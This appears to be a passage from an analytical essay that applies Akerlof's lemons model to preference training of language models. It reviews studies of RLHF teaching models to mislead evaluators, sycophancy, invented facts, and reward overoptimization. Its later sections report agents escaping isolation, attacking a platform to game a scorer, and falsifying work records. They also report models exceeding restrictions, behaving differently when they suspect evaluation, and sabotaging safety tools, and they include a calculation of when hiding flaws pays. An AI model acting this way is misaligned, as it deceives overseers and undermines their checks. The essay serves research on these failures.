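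Crowdworkers also tended to prefer corrections with explanations to persuasive falsehoods, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and weren't the users who held the misconceptions. The falsehoods were more convincing than most that labellers would meet, because the researchers had generated 4,096 persuasive answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

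The explanation probably helped because a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether a bare correction is true, but can partly check one that comes with a good explanation. Some of the difference may have come from style, since people wrote the bare corrections and a model wrote the explained ones. But to the extent that sound answers can include reasons that readers can check, labels favour them and the lemons argument fails.

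Labels can also contain information that most labellers lack. In the earlier example, if one evaluator in four notices answer B's false claim and the rest choose at random, answer A wins 56% of comparisons and has a learned lead of 0.23 points. After about 300 labels, that lead is twice its typical error. A reward model that learns the lead will rank A first every time, although a randomly chosen labeller does so only 56% of the time. In Akerlof's example, by contrast, no buyer can tell a good car from a bad one, so buyers' choices can't reveal the difference.

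A small bias is enough to cancel this advantage. If B also agrees with the user, and every evaluator adds 0.24 points for agreement, the largest effect Sharma and colleagues estimated, A's share of wins falls back to 50%.

A developer who knows how well the evaluators judge can recover some of what they miss. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an evaluator's choices are likely to match their real values, and the resulting reward models give more weight to factuality. In the example without the bias, a developer who knew that only one evaluator in four had noticed the false claim could work out from the 56% that A won 73% of the time among those who noticed it. This only works if some evaluators notice the claim.

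## Has training on preferences lowered hidden quality in experiments?

Labellers overlook some false claims, but they also reward answers whose reasons they can check. Only experiments can show how these two tendencies together affect a policy's hidden quality. The accounts compared so far predict different results.

| Account | Prediction for hidden quality | Result that would count against it |
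|---|---|---|
| Lemons market | Sound outputs disappear wherever evaluators can't recognise them | Unseen quality holds steady or rises |
| Misplaced effort | Unchecked features decline where they compete with checked ones | A decline where nothing is scarce |
| Covariance rule | Either direction, depending on whether sound or flawed outputs tend to score higher | A change opposite to the one the scores imply |

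An experiment can test the covariance rule only if it reports how sound and flawed outputs score as well as the final quality, because without those scores the rule is compatible with any outcome.

### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. It used two tasks that have recorded correct answers but take a person some time to check. In the first, the model picks one of two answers to a reading-comprehension question from the QuALITY dataset and argues for it. The passages are roughly 5,000 tokens long. In the second, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem, 34 on average.

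Both policies had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate example solutions. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried evaluator. People in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

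Other people then judged the outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
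|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise of 24 points in reading and 18 in programming. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

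Carelessness doesn't explain it either. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540). But the trained policy's mistakes were harder to find. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and some contained invented statistics. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to spot.

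Even at face value, these results don't show a decline in hidden quality, because correctness stayed about the same. Instead, training made the same kind of evaluator worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Akerlof's model doesn't include this effect, because its buyers are equally ignorant throughout and its owners can't make a lemon look better.

### A reward model that never saw the story

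Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique from December 2025 that also appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They were trying to build on the experiment when they noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models never received the passage. A reward model was given only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The policy received only the start of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. When the researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% did not contain enough to settle the question. In most cases, then, the policy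 could only guess an answer and argue for it.

They repaired the version that used the Chatbot Arena type of reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, which required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because the original couldn't take in such long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of after, and told the reward model which of the policy's quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed close to 50%, the level of random guessing.

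The repaired run is evidence against the lemons prediction. The reward model had learned from general human preferences, and it still favoured correct answers enough to raise accuracy by 23 points. A reward model processes all of a 5,000-token passage, which a person can't read carefully in three minutes, so it can apply a human preference for well-supported answers to evidence that a hurried person would skip. But the quotation check also helped make a hidden feature visible, and ordinary labellers rarely have such a tool, so the result may be more favourable than that of a typical training run.

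Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because they wanted to see what a policy learns from flawed supervision, and real evaluators can't check long documents either. The lead author pointed out that human judges in an earlier study weren't given the full text of the story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as verified quotations, and that Wen's paper doesn't mention the restrictions. That last charge is slightly too strong, since a table in the appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model and the passage isn't among them. But the main text describes the method as a standard pipeline, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about documents that neither it nor its reward model could read.

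The reply would be stronger if the reward model had resembled the evaluators. The evaluators had too little time, but they had the passage and could catch some false claims, while the reward model could catch none. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when a reward model has no access to the facts, but weak evidence about how much a typical developer's training misleads people.

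Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. Their repair changed the language model, the prompts and the access to the story all at once.

To separate these changes, they kept the new model and prompts but hid the story from the reward model again and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed near chance, whereas it had fallen as the reward rose when they reran the original code. Missing information alone therefore stopped the policy from improving but didn't make it worse. The covariance rule predicts this when the reward is unrelated to correctness, as in the earlier example where polish was equally common in sound and flawed answers. The lemons model predicts instead that correct answers would be driven out.

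### The programming result

The main criticism doesn't apply to the programs, because the reward came from running them, but there are smaller problems. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions before the policy saw them, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues note that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which would also be harder to read.

The covariance rule doesn't easily explain this result. A correct program passes every test, including the two easiest, so it never scores below a wrong one. Chandna and colleagues found that 35% of the untrained policy's programs were correct. If 40% of the wrong ones (26% of all programs) passed the two easy tests, keeping only the programs that pass would raise the correct share to 35 / (35 + 26), or 57%, but in the experiment the share hardly changed.

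Part of the gap may come from averaging over problems. Selection works only among outputs for the same prompt, so it can't change the success rate on a problem that the policy always or never solves. The missing parts of the descriptions could also have made correct programs hard to find. Or training may have produced new programs that passed easy tests without solving the problem. The rule can't predict this from the untrained policy's outputs. This last explanation is supported by the fact that the trained policy's wrong programs often passed tests that the evaluators had written and that weren't used in training.

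Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness, using the recorded answers and the full sets of tests. Correctness then rose on both tasks, and wrong outputs became only a little more convincing. Human approval rose slightly or fell, partly because nothing rewarded the policy for the reading task for explaining its answers well. The policies trained on weaker rewards could therefore have learned to be more correct, but those rewards reinforced correctness too little.

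### The same method, different directions

If the outcome depends on the base policy as well as the labels, similar training should help some models and harm others. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, to seven models that had already learned to follow instructions. They then used GPT-4o mini to score the factual reliability of each answer from 0 to 10, and counted any answer below 5 as a hallucination, meaning it contained noticeable factual errors.

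| Model | Hallucinations before | Hallucinations after | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | +0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | −0.40 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | −0.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | +0.10 |

Hallucinations became more common in five models and less common in two. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the increases to preference training rewarding fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct. That explanation is incomplete, because hallucinations fell in the two models that had the most to begin with. The average score shows a milder effect, rising in four models and falling in three.

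This pattern fits the covariance rule better than it fits a general tendency for sound answers to disappear. Labels that favour fluent answers would tend to select against a model's mistakes if those mistakes are mostly clumsy, but not if they are already fluent. However, nobody measured whether the two groups differ in this way, and some of the changes are small enough to be noise. The AI model that scored the answers had also labelled the training data for factuality, and some of that data was synthetic.

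Hidden quality can fall further when the evaluator wants to hear the false statement. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI shop assistant that had information on whether a product had the feature a customer asked for. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed it was there 12% of the time before training for user satisfaction and 68% of the time afterwards. A customer who can't inspect the product will be happier with "yes" than with "no", so the reward directly favours the false answer.

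### From a peak to a plateau

Researchers need a quality judgement for every output to measure the effect of optimisation pressure, and paying people for these judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. The gold model supplied the preference labels, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the smaller models. The gold model could then score the policy at every stage.

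As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection the gold reward followed the curve

> gain in gold reward = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base policy

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, gold reward peaks at a divergence of 4 and returns to its starting level at 16. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that methods without a separate reward model also show this rise and fall.

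Lambert describes an early version of this test with human labels, in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used to train the language model stopped carrying over to the other. But labellers with the same habits had supplied both halves, so the test would have missed any error that all of them failed to notice.

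In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' approach with newer models and looked at what the policies had learned. In economics, "rent" can mean income that a firm obtains from a regulator without producing anything of value. Wang, Du and colleagues use the term for the part of the reward that the gold reward doesn't support.

Wang and colleagues trained small policies from two model families, Qwen and Llama, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against reward models from the same families. Two larger reward models supplied the gold reward, and their scores for answers to 20,000 prompts provided the preference labels for training the smaller reward models. The Qwen reward model learned faster, so they gave it fewer labels so that both reached about 80% accuracy on unseen pairs. They then ran each of the four pairings of policy and reward model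 three times, for 600 training steps each time.

The measure of unbacked reward compares the two gains, both in standard deviations:

> unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in the reward model's score)

If the reward model's score rises by 2 and gold reward rises by 1.2, the other 0.8 is unbacked, so the unbacked share is 40%. By the end of training, this share was 41% and 43% for the two Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the two Llama policies. It grew during training. In one run it rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, because gold reward had stopped rising by about step 370 while the reward model's score kept rising.

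However, gold reward fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. When the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, AI judges from a third family preferred the policy's final answers to its earlier ones in 67% of comparisons. By both measures, overall quality improved and then levelled off.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty for moving away from the base policy. A looser penalty gave a loss of 0.067 standard deviations, and tighter ones gave at most 0.007. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports no measurable benefit from such a penalty, but the two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared gold reward at a given distance from the base policy. A penalty can still keep the policy from moving far enough for gold reward to decline.

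### Invention and deflection

An average over ordinary prompts can hide changes in one kind of quality, so Wang and colleagues tested the policies on 300 factual questions and 300 requests about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of a fictitious Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014. The table shows the results before and after training, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

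| Policy | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 49% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen reward model | 35% | 55% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, Llama reward model | 21% | 12% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 44% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen reward model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama reward model | 2% | 0% | 98% | 30% |

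Correct answers became less common in all four pairings, although the gold reward on ordinary prompts had gone up. This is the clearest decline in hidden quality in these experiments, but it took two quite different forms.

Policies trained against the Qwen reward model answered nearly everything and made up what they didn't know. Before training, this reward model scored invented details about half to three quarters of a standard deviation above an honest admission of uncertainty. Correct answers fell by only five or six points, and with 300 questions, chance could account for part of the drop.

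Policies trained against the Llama reward model mostly stopped answering. Instead, they explained how to look the answer up, recommended sources and generally made a show of diligence. This only superficially resembles Akerlof's vanishing market, in which the good cars leave first. The resemblance is strongest for the Llama policy, whose correct answers fell from 35% to 2%, but its wrong answers disappeared as well. The Qwen policy's wrong answers fell by three quarters and its correct ones by only half, so about 64% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 46% before.

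A shortage of effort doesn't explain the deflection either. Training with the Llama reward model lengthened the Qwen policy's average response from 218 tokens to 847, which is enough room to answer a factual question and also advise the reader where to look it up. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the policy answered twice as many of these questions correctly before training.

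The sycophancy test comes closest to a case where lemons logic and the covariance rule disagree. Wang and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to the factual questions and measured how much more often the policies gave the wrong answer. The gold reward models scored answers that followed the suggestion 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than the rest, while the reward models used in training scored both groups about the same. The training reward therefore didn't measure this kind of hidden quality, and nothing correlated with it seemed to earn much reward either.

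Sycophancy hardly changed. Before training, among responses that chose one of the two options, a wrong suggestion raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy. After training, the effect was within 9 points of its original size in every pairing of policy and reward model, though the estimate for the Llama policy trained against the Llama reward model is very uncertain because that policy so rarely gave an answer. The covariance rule predicts no change, whereas the lemons model predicts that independent answers would disappear. The effect may also have been stable because the training prompts rarely contained mistaken suggestions. But they rarely asked about nonexistent laws either, and the policies' behaviour on those questions changed a great deal.

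One result fits the covariance rule less well. The Llama reward model scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty on the untrained Llama policy's outputs, yet training against that reward model reduced invention from 95% to 30%. Training had apparently produced a third kind of response that scored higher than both. As in the programming experiment, scores for the untrained policy's outputs poorly predicted the effect of training once it had produced a new kind of response.

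The gold reward models supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether human labellers miss errors. The gold models could partly detect when an answer followed a wrong suggestion, but the smaller reward models failed to learn the difference. More labels reduce that kind of failure, but not errors that labellers miss. In a best-of-64 test, the unbacked share fell from 42% with 5,000 labelled pairs to 17% with 80,000.

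Small models may also exaggerate the problem, since they know fewer facts and make weaker reward models. But Wang and colleagues also found one of the small models' habits, adding headings, lists and other formatting, in larger public models. Formatting had accounted for 35% of the Qwen policy's unbacked reward under the Qwen reward model. In three published model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of formatted answers rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in the final stage, where programs checked the answers.

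### When users' clicks became the reward

The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case from a widely used product. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed to the sycophancy. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

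Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had liked the update. It completed the release on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

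The episode shows that feedback can favour a worse model in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the clicks, because OpenAI altered several things at once and hasn't published a comparison that separates them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. Their doubts are about training on the judgements of paid annotators, who have no personal stake in the answer.

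The update's sycophancy also became noticeable over many conversations and several days, whereas a click records a reaction to one pleasant answer. In economists' terms, sycophancy was an experience good, meaning people could judge it only through use, but the company had treated it as something they could judge on sight.

Training on users' reactions has caused similar problems for other developers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with a reward model that predicted whether users would leave a "love" reaction, then testing each version on at least a million prompts from live traffic. Giving this prediction a moderate weight in training raised the rate of "love" reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. The heavily weighted version also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

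*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots designed to be engaging, reports a pattern that may explain why. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where people exchange thanks and good wishes, so a reward model trained on the clicks could learn to favor farewells. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, which trained the reward model to favor long answers over useful questions. After finding such biases and running an experiment that failed, the developers judged the reward model's predictions unsuitable for training the policy directly and kept them only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

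## Does the model know its output is flawed, and does it choose to hide it?

The owner of a lemon has driven the car, knows what is wrong with it, and sells it for that reason. A language model that gives an evaluator an invented reference may have no information that the reference is false. It may have that information but write the same answer it would have written otherwise. Or, like the owner, it may act on the information, hiding the flaw to get a better score. The covariance rule can't separate these cases, because if evaluators prefer the answer with the invented reference, training makes such answers more common in all three.

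### Recognising a flaw without naming it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure how well language models recognise their own mistakes. They trained each model to answer a question, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and describe the flaw. Because each model learned to do all three together, any information it used to judge an answer should also have been available when it criticised one. The main question-answering task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

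The researchers compared how well the model judged answers with how well it criticised them. They drew two answers from the model and chose the better one in two ways. The first way relied on the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, people assessed whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was, and the researchers kept the answer with the milder problem. If the model's estimates picked better answers than its written criticisms did, it had presumably recognised problems that it hadn't put into words.

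For the summaries and a logic puzzle, choosing answers by the model's estimates worked better than choosing them by its written criticisms. With the summaries, the gap was about the same size in weaker and stronger models. In six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension task, however, choosing by the criticisms worked better. Saunders and colleagues point out that criticisms have a built-in advantage, because a model can suggest a flaw it is unsure about and leave the checking to someone else.

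Even where the gap favours the estimates, the model may not know what is wrong with an answer. Saunders and colleagues suggest it might just recognise the writing style of a labeller whose answers tend to be weak. Similarly, a buyer can distrust a particular garage without knowing which part of the car will fail.

These models had learned only by imitating human examples, so no reward had trained them to hide flaws. Models can therefore have knowledge they don't express even when training hasn't rewarded concealment. The size of the gap in 2022 is a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable and go through much more reinforcement learning.

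### Claims that stop following beliefs

Preference training can also weaken the link between what a model has been told and what it tells a user. In the AI shop assistant experiment, Liang and colleagues prepared three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one version, the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it was told that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it was told neither. The table shows how often the assistant, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, claimed that the product had the feature.

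| Assistant's information | Before training for user satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The information still had some effect after training, since the assistant was more likely to claim a feature that was there. But the effect was much weaker, with Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, falling from 0.575 to 0.269.

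The middle row doesn't fit Akerlof's model, in which sellers exploit private knowledge of their cars' faults. False assurance increased most in this row, even though the assistant had no information about a flaw.

The assistant might also have become worse at telling which products had the feature. To test this, Liang and colleagues put the question to the model separately, in multiple-choice form, and took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth:

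> index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to each of five products having a feature, and a 10% probability to each of five others having it. If it claims the feature for the first five and denies it for the rest, the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for three of the second five, the index is 0.5. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs.

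Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. That seems a fair reading of this experiment, but the measured belief is another answer from the same model, and training might have changed that answer too.

The flaw was also unusually easy to detect here, because the product information was in the prompt. A model that produces a false reference from memory would have to work out that the study doesn't exist. The policies in the previous section's experiments may have had no comparable information to ignore when they invented details about fictitious laws.

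Liang and colleagues also looked at paltering, which is misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% after training, and the loss to customers associated with it nearly doubled. Paltering looks more like a use of private knowledge than a flat "yes" does, because it leaves out the facts that would put the customer off. But a model that had only learned to mention pleasant facts would leave out the same ones.

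The shop is also an extreme case. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, paltering and three other forms of misleading language each increased by about 8–10%. The AI judge that classified these answers usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but the humans often disagreed with one another about how to classify them.

### Bad science without cheats

Misleading work can spread even if nobody knows it is misleading. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 research labs that never cheat. Each lab has a level of effort between 1 and 100. Labs that put in more effort take longer over each study but produce fewer false positives, meaning results that support a false hypothesis. In the simplest version, labs test only new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and journals publish only positive results.

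When every lab detects 80% of the true hypotheses, the false-positive rate is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × effort). The model's formulas then give these results.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting level) | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

After each round, an old lab closes and a well-published lab founds a new one, which copies its founder's methods with occasional small random changes. No lab ever changes its own methods, yet over a million rounds average effort collapses and false findings come to dominate. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked animals had more offspring, without any individual stretching its neck.

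Punishment didn't stop the decline. In one version, a lab lost 100 times the value of a finding if another lab failed to reproduce it. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were attempts to reproduce earlier ones.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. Labs were supposed to differ in how often they repeated earlier studies, but the error kept these differences from affecting what the labs did. In the corrected version, repeat studies took over almost completely for a while before new research displaced them, but effort still collapsed.

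Publications correspond to reward in preference training, and true findings correspond to hidden quality. A lab doesn't know which of its findings are false, so it isn't selling lemons in Akerlof's sense. It just has research habits that lead to publication. Similarly, a policy may sometimes confidently make something up for no particular reason. If evaluators like the result, training makes the policy do this more often, whether or not the model represents the claims as false.

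The direction of selection depends on what can vary, as under the covariance rule. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models labs that can spend effort on theory to find hypotheses more likely to be true. In that model, careful methods spread again, and false findings fall to a technical minimum even though nobody tries to reproduce earlier results.

### Agents that reason about their grader

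The simulation shows that flawed work can spread without anyone intending it to. It doesn't show that AI models have no intentions, because a process without intentions can produce something that has them, as evolution produced humans.

The clearest evidence of purpose comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks with an automatic scorer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had received tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to solve. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked,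 so that they could trick it into passing them.

The agents had a way to obtain answers the scorer would accept, but they held back because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they got those answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. Agents still spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and some tried to alter the records of their own work. METR found falsified entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined.

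It is hard to explain this as only a habit that earlier rewards had strengthened. The agents formed a belief about their grader from something they had read, and they acted on it. They wanted to pass, they knew their solutions weren't legitimate, and this knowledge affected what they tried to put on the record. In these respects they were much more like Akerlof's seller than the simulated labs were.

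Some agents, though, risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. The agents aimed most of their efforts at the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

The investigators inferred these motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which isn't always reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may differ from what drove its actions, and that its reports may conceal failures. METR also had to use AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. Still, a collective effort on this scale probably had something to do with the aim the agents kept writing down.

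The incident took place during testing, and a program did the grading, so it isn't direct evidence about training on human preferences. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The investigation didn't cover that, so it can't show whether agents had also been hiding flaws from the process that rewarded them.

Other recent cases show purposeful behaviour but less sign of hiding. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on data, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Working around an obstacle to finish a task is different from hiding that the finished work is bad. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates each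 incident separately on how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and on what it did to avoid detection.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but had seen active concealment only rarely, and in earlier versions. It did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals".

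*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), places these behaviours on a scale. At the lower end, a model produces longer or more flattering answers because such answers tend to score well, which requires no idea of who is scoring. Further up, it exploits a particular judge's weaknesses or tampers with the tests. The survey argues that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can spread to other situations.

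An experiment by Anthropic offers similar evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained in real coding environments began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. The model was experimental, so the result shows that this can happen, but not that it is common.

### What strategy would change in training

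Suppose an agent has done a piece of work with a flaw in it. Admitting the flaw earns a reward of 0.2. Hiding it earns 1 if nobody checks and −1 if somebody does. If the chance of a check is c, hiding earns

> (1 − c) × 1 + c × (−1) = 1 − 2c

on average, so it pays whenever c is below 40%.

Suppose training contains two kinds of task in equal numbers, one with a 10% chance of a check and the other with a 90% chance. A policy that can't tell them apart faces a 50% chance of a check on average, so hiding flaws earns 0 on average and training favours admitting every flaw. If the policy can tell them apart, it earns 0.8 on average by hiding flaws in the first kind of task, and in the second it earns more by admitting flaws than by hiding them.

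Selection alone can produce this second policy, because both kinds of task occur in training. A strategic model would differ on a new kind of task, where it could estimate the chance of a check and decide whether to hide the flaw before any reward had shaped its response. Scores from earlier outputs would then predict its next behavior poorly, and a developer who used the covariance rule to predict the effects of training could miss the change.

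A strategic model could also behave differently when it thought it was in training. There is some evidence of this, at least for safety tests. The brokerage Upstox reports on its news site that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being trained or evaluated, and generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected it was. Anthropic called the effect moderate and didn't think it kept the company from finding important problems.

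Like Akerlof's seller, such a model would have private knowledge of the flaw and a purpose which that knowledge serves. It still couldn't withdraw, since even a refusal gets a score. It could deliberately submit worse work than it is capable of, which would be a little like keeping a good car off the market. But if the better work would have scored higher, the model would have a reason to do this only if it valued something else more than the score, and that other value would act as its reservation price.

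A model that strategically sought high scores would therefore produce sound work when that was the easiest way to score well, and disguise flawed work otherwise. It would not drive out sound outputs in the way Akerlof describes.

### Whether to call it deception

The formal definition of "deceptive inflation" doesn't require intent. In everyday language, though, deceiving someone usually means misleading them on purpose, and people disagree about whether a language model can do that.

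Liang and colleagues think an AI system can be deceptive even if it has no experience of intending anything. They propose to judge a system by how it internally represents reality, which they call its effective belief, and by which outcomes it prioritises, which they call its effective intent. On this view, an assistant can be deceptive if it has read that a product lacks a feature and tells a customer that the product has it. They contrast their view with that of Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who hold that an AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and that the relevant intentions are those of its designers.

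A more practical objection to calling the shop assistant deceptive is that it gave false assurances even more often when it had no information, which looks more like indifference than a plan to mislead. The Bullshit Index can't distinguish the two. A salesman who lies only about missing features and one who has never looked at the product sheet would both get a high score, because both say "yes" about nearly every product.

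Changing the consequences without further training could help distinguish a plan to please customers from a fixed habit of saying "yes". If the assistant learned that disappointed customers would return the product and lower its rating, a plan should change, whereas a habit should continue. In Malenfant's safety-check game, which varied the payoffs in this way, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices followed its own reward and Fable 5's mostly didn't. Whether "choosing" is the right word may therefore depend on the model.

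The word "deception" fits the ExploitGym agents better, since they tried to create a false record to pass a check they expected. They were mostly trying to fool a program, but a person who forged documents to pass an automatic check would still be practicing deception. There is much weaker evidence that ordinary chatbot answers are meant to deceive, and selection is enough to explain why pleasing falsehoods become more common.

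## Who in the making of preference data behaves like Akerlof's sellers?

Labellers know whether they read both answers before choosing one, but the company buying the labels usually doesn't. Labellers can also stop working if the pay is too low, whereas an output can't withdraw from training. The lemons model may therefore fit the people who supply preference data better than it fits the outputs they judge.

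### Careful and careless labellers

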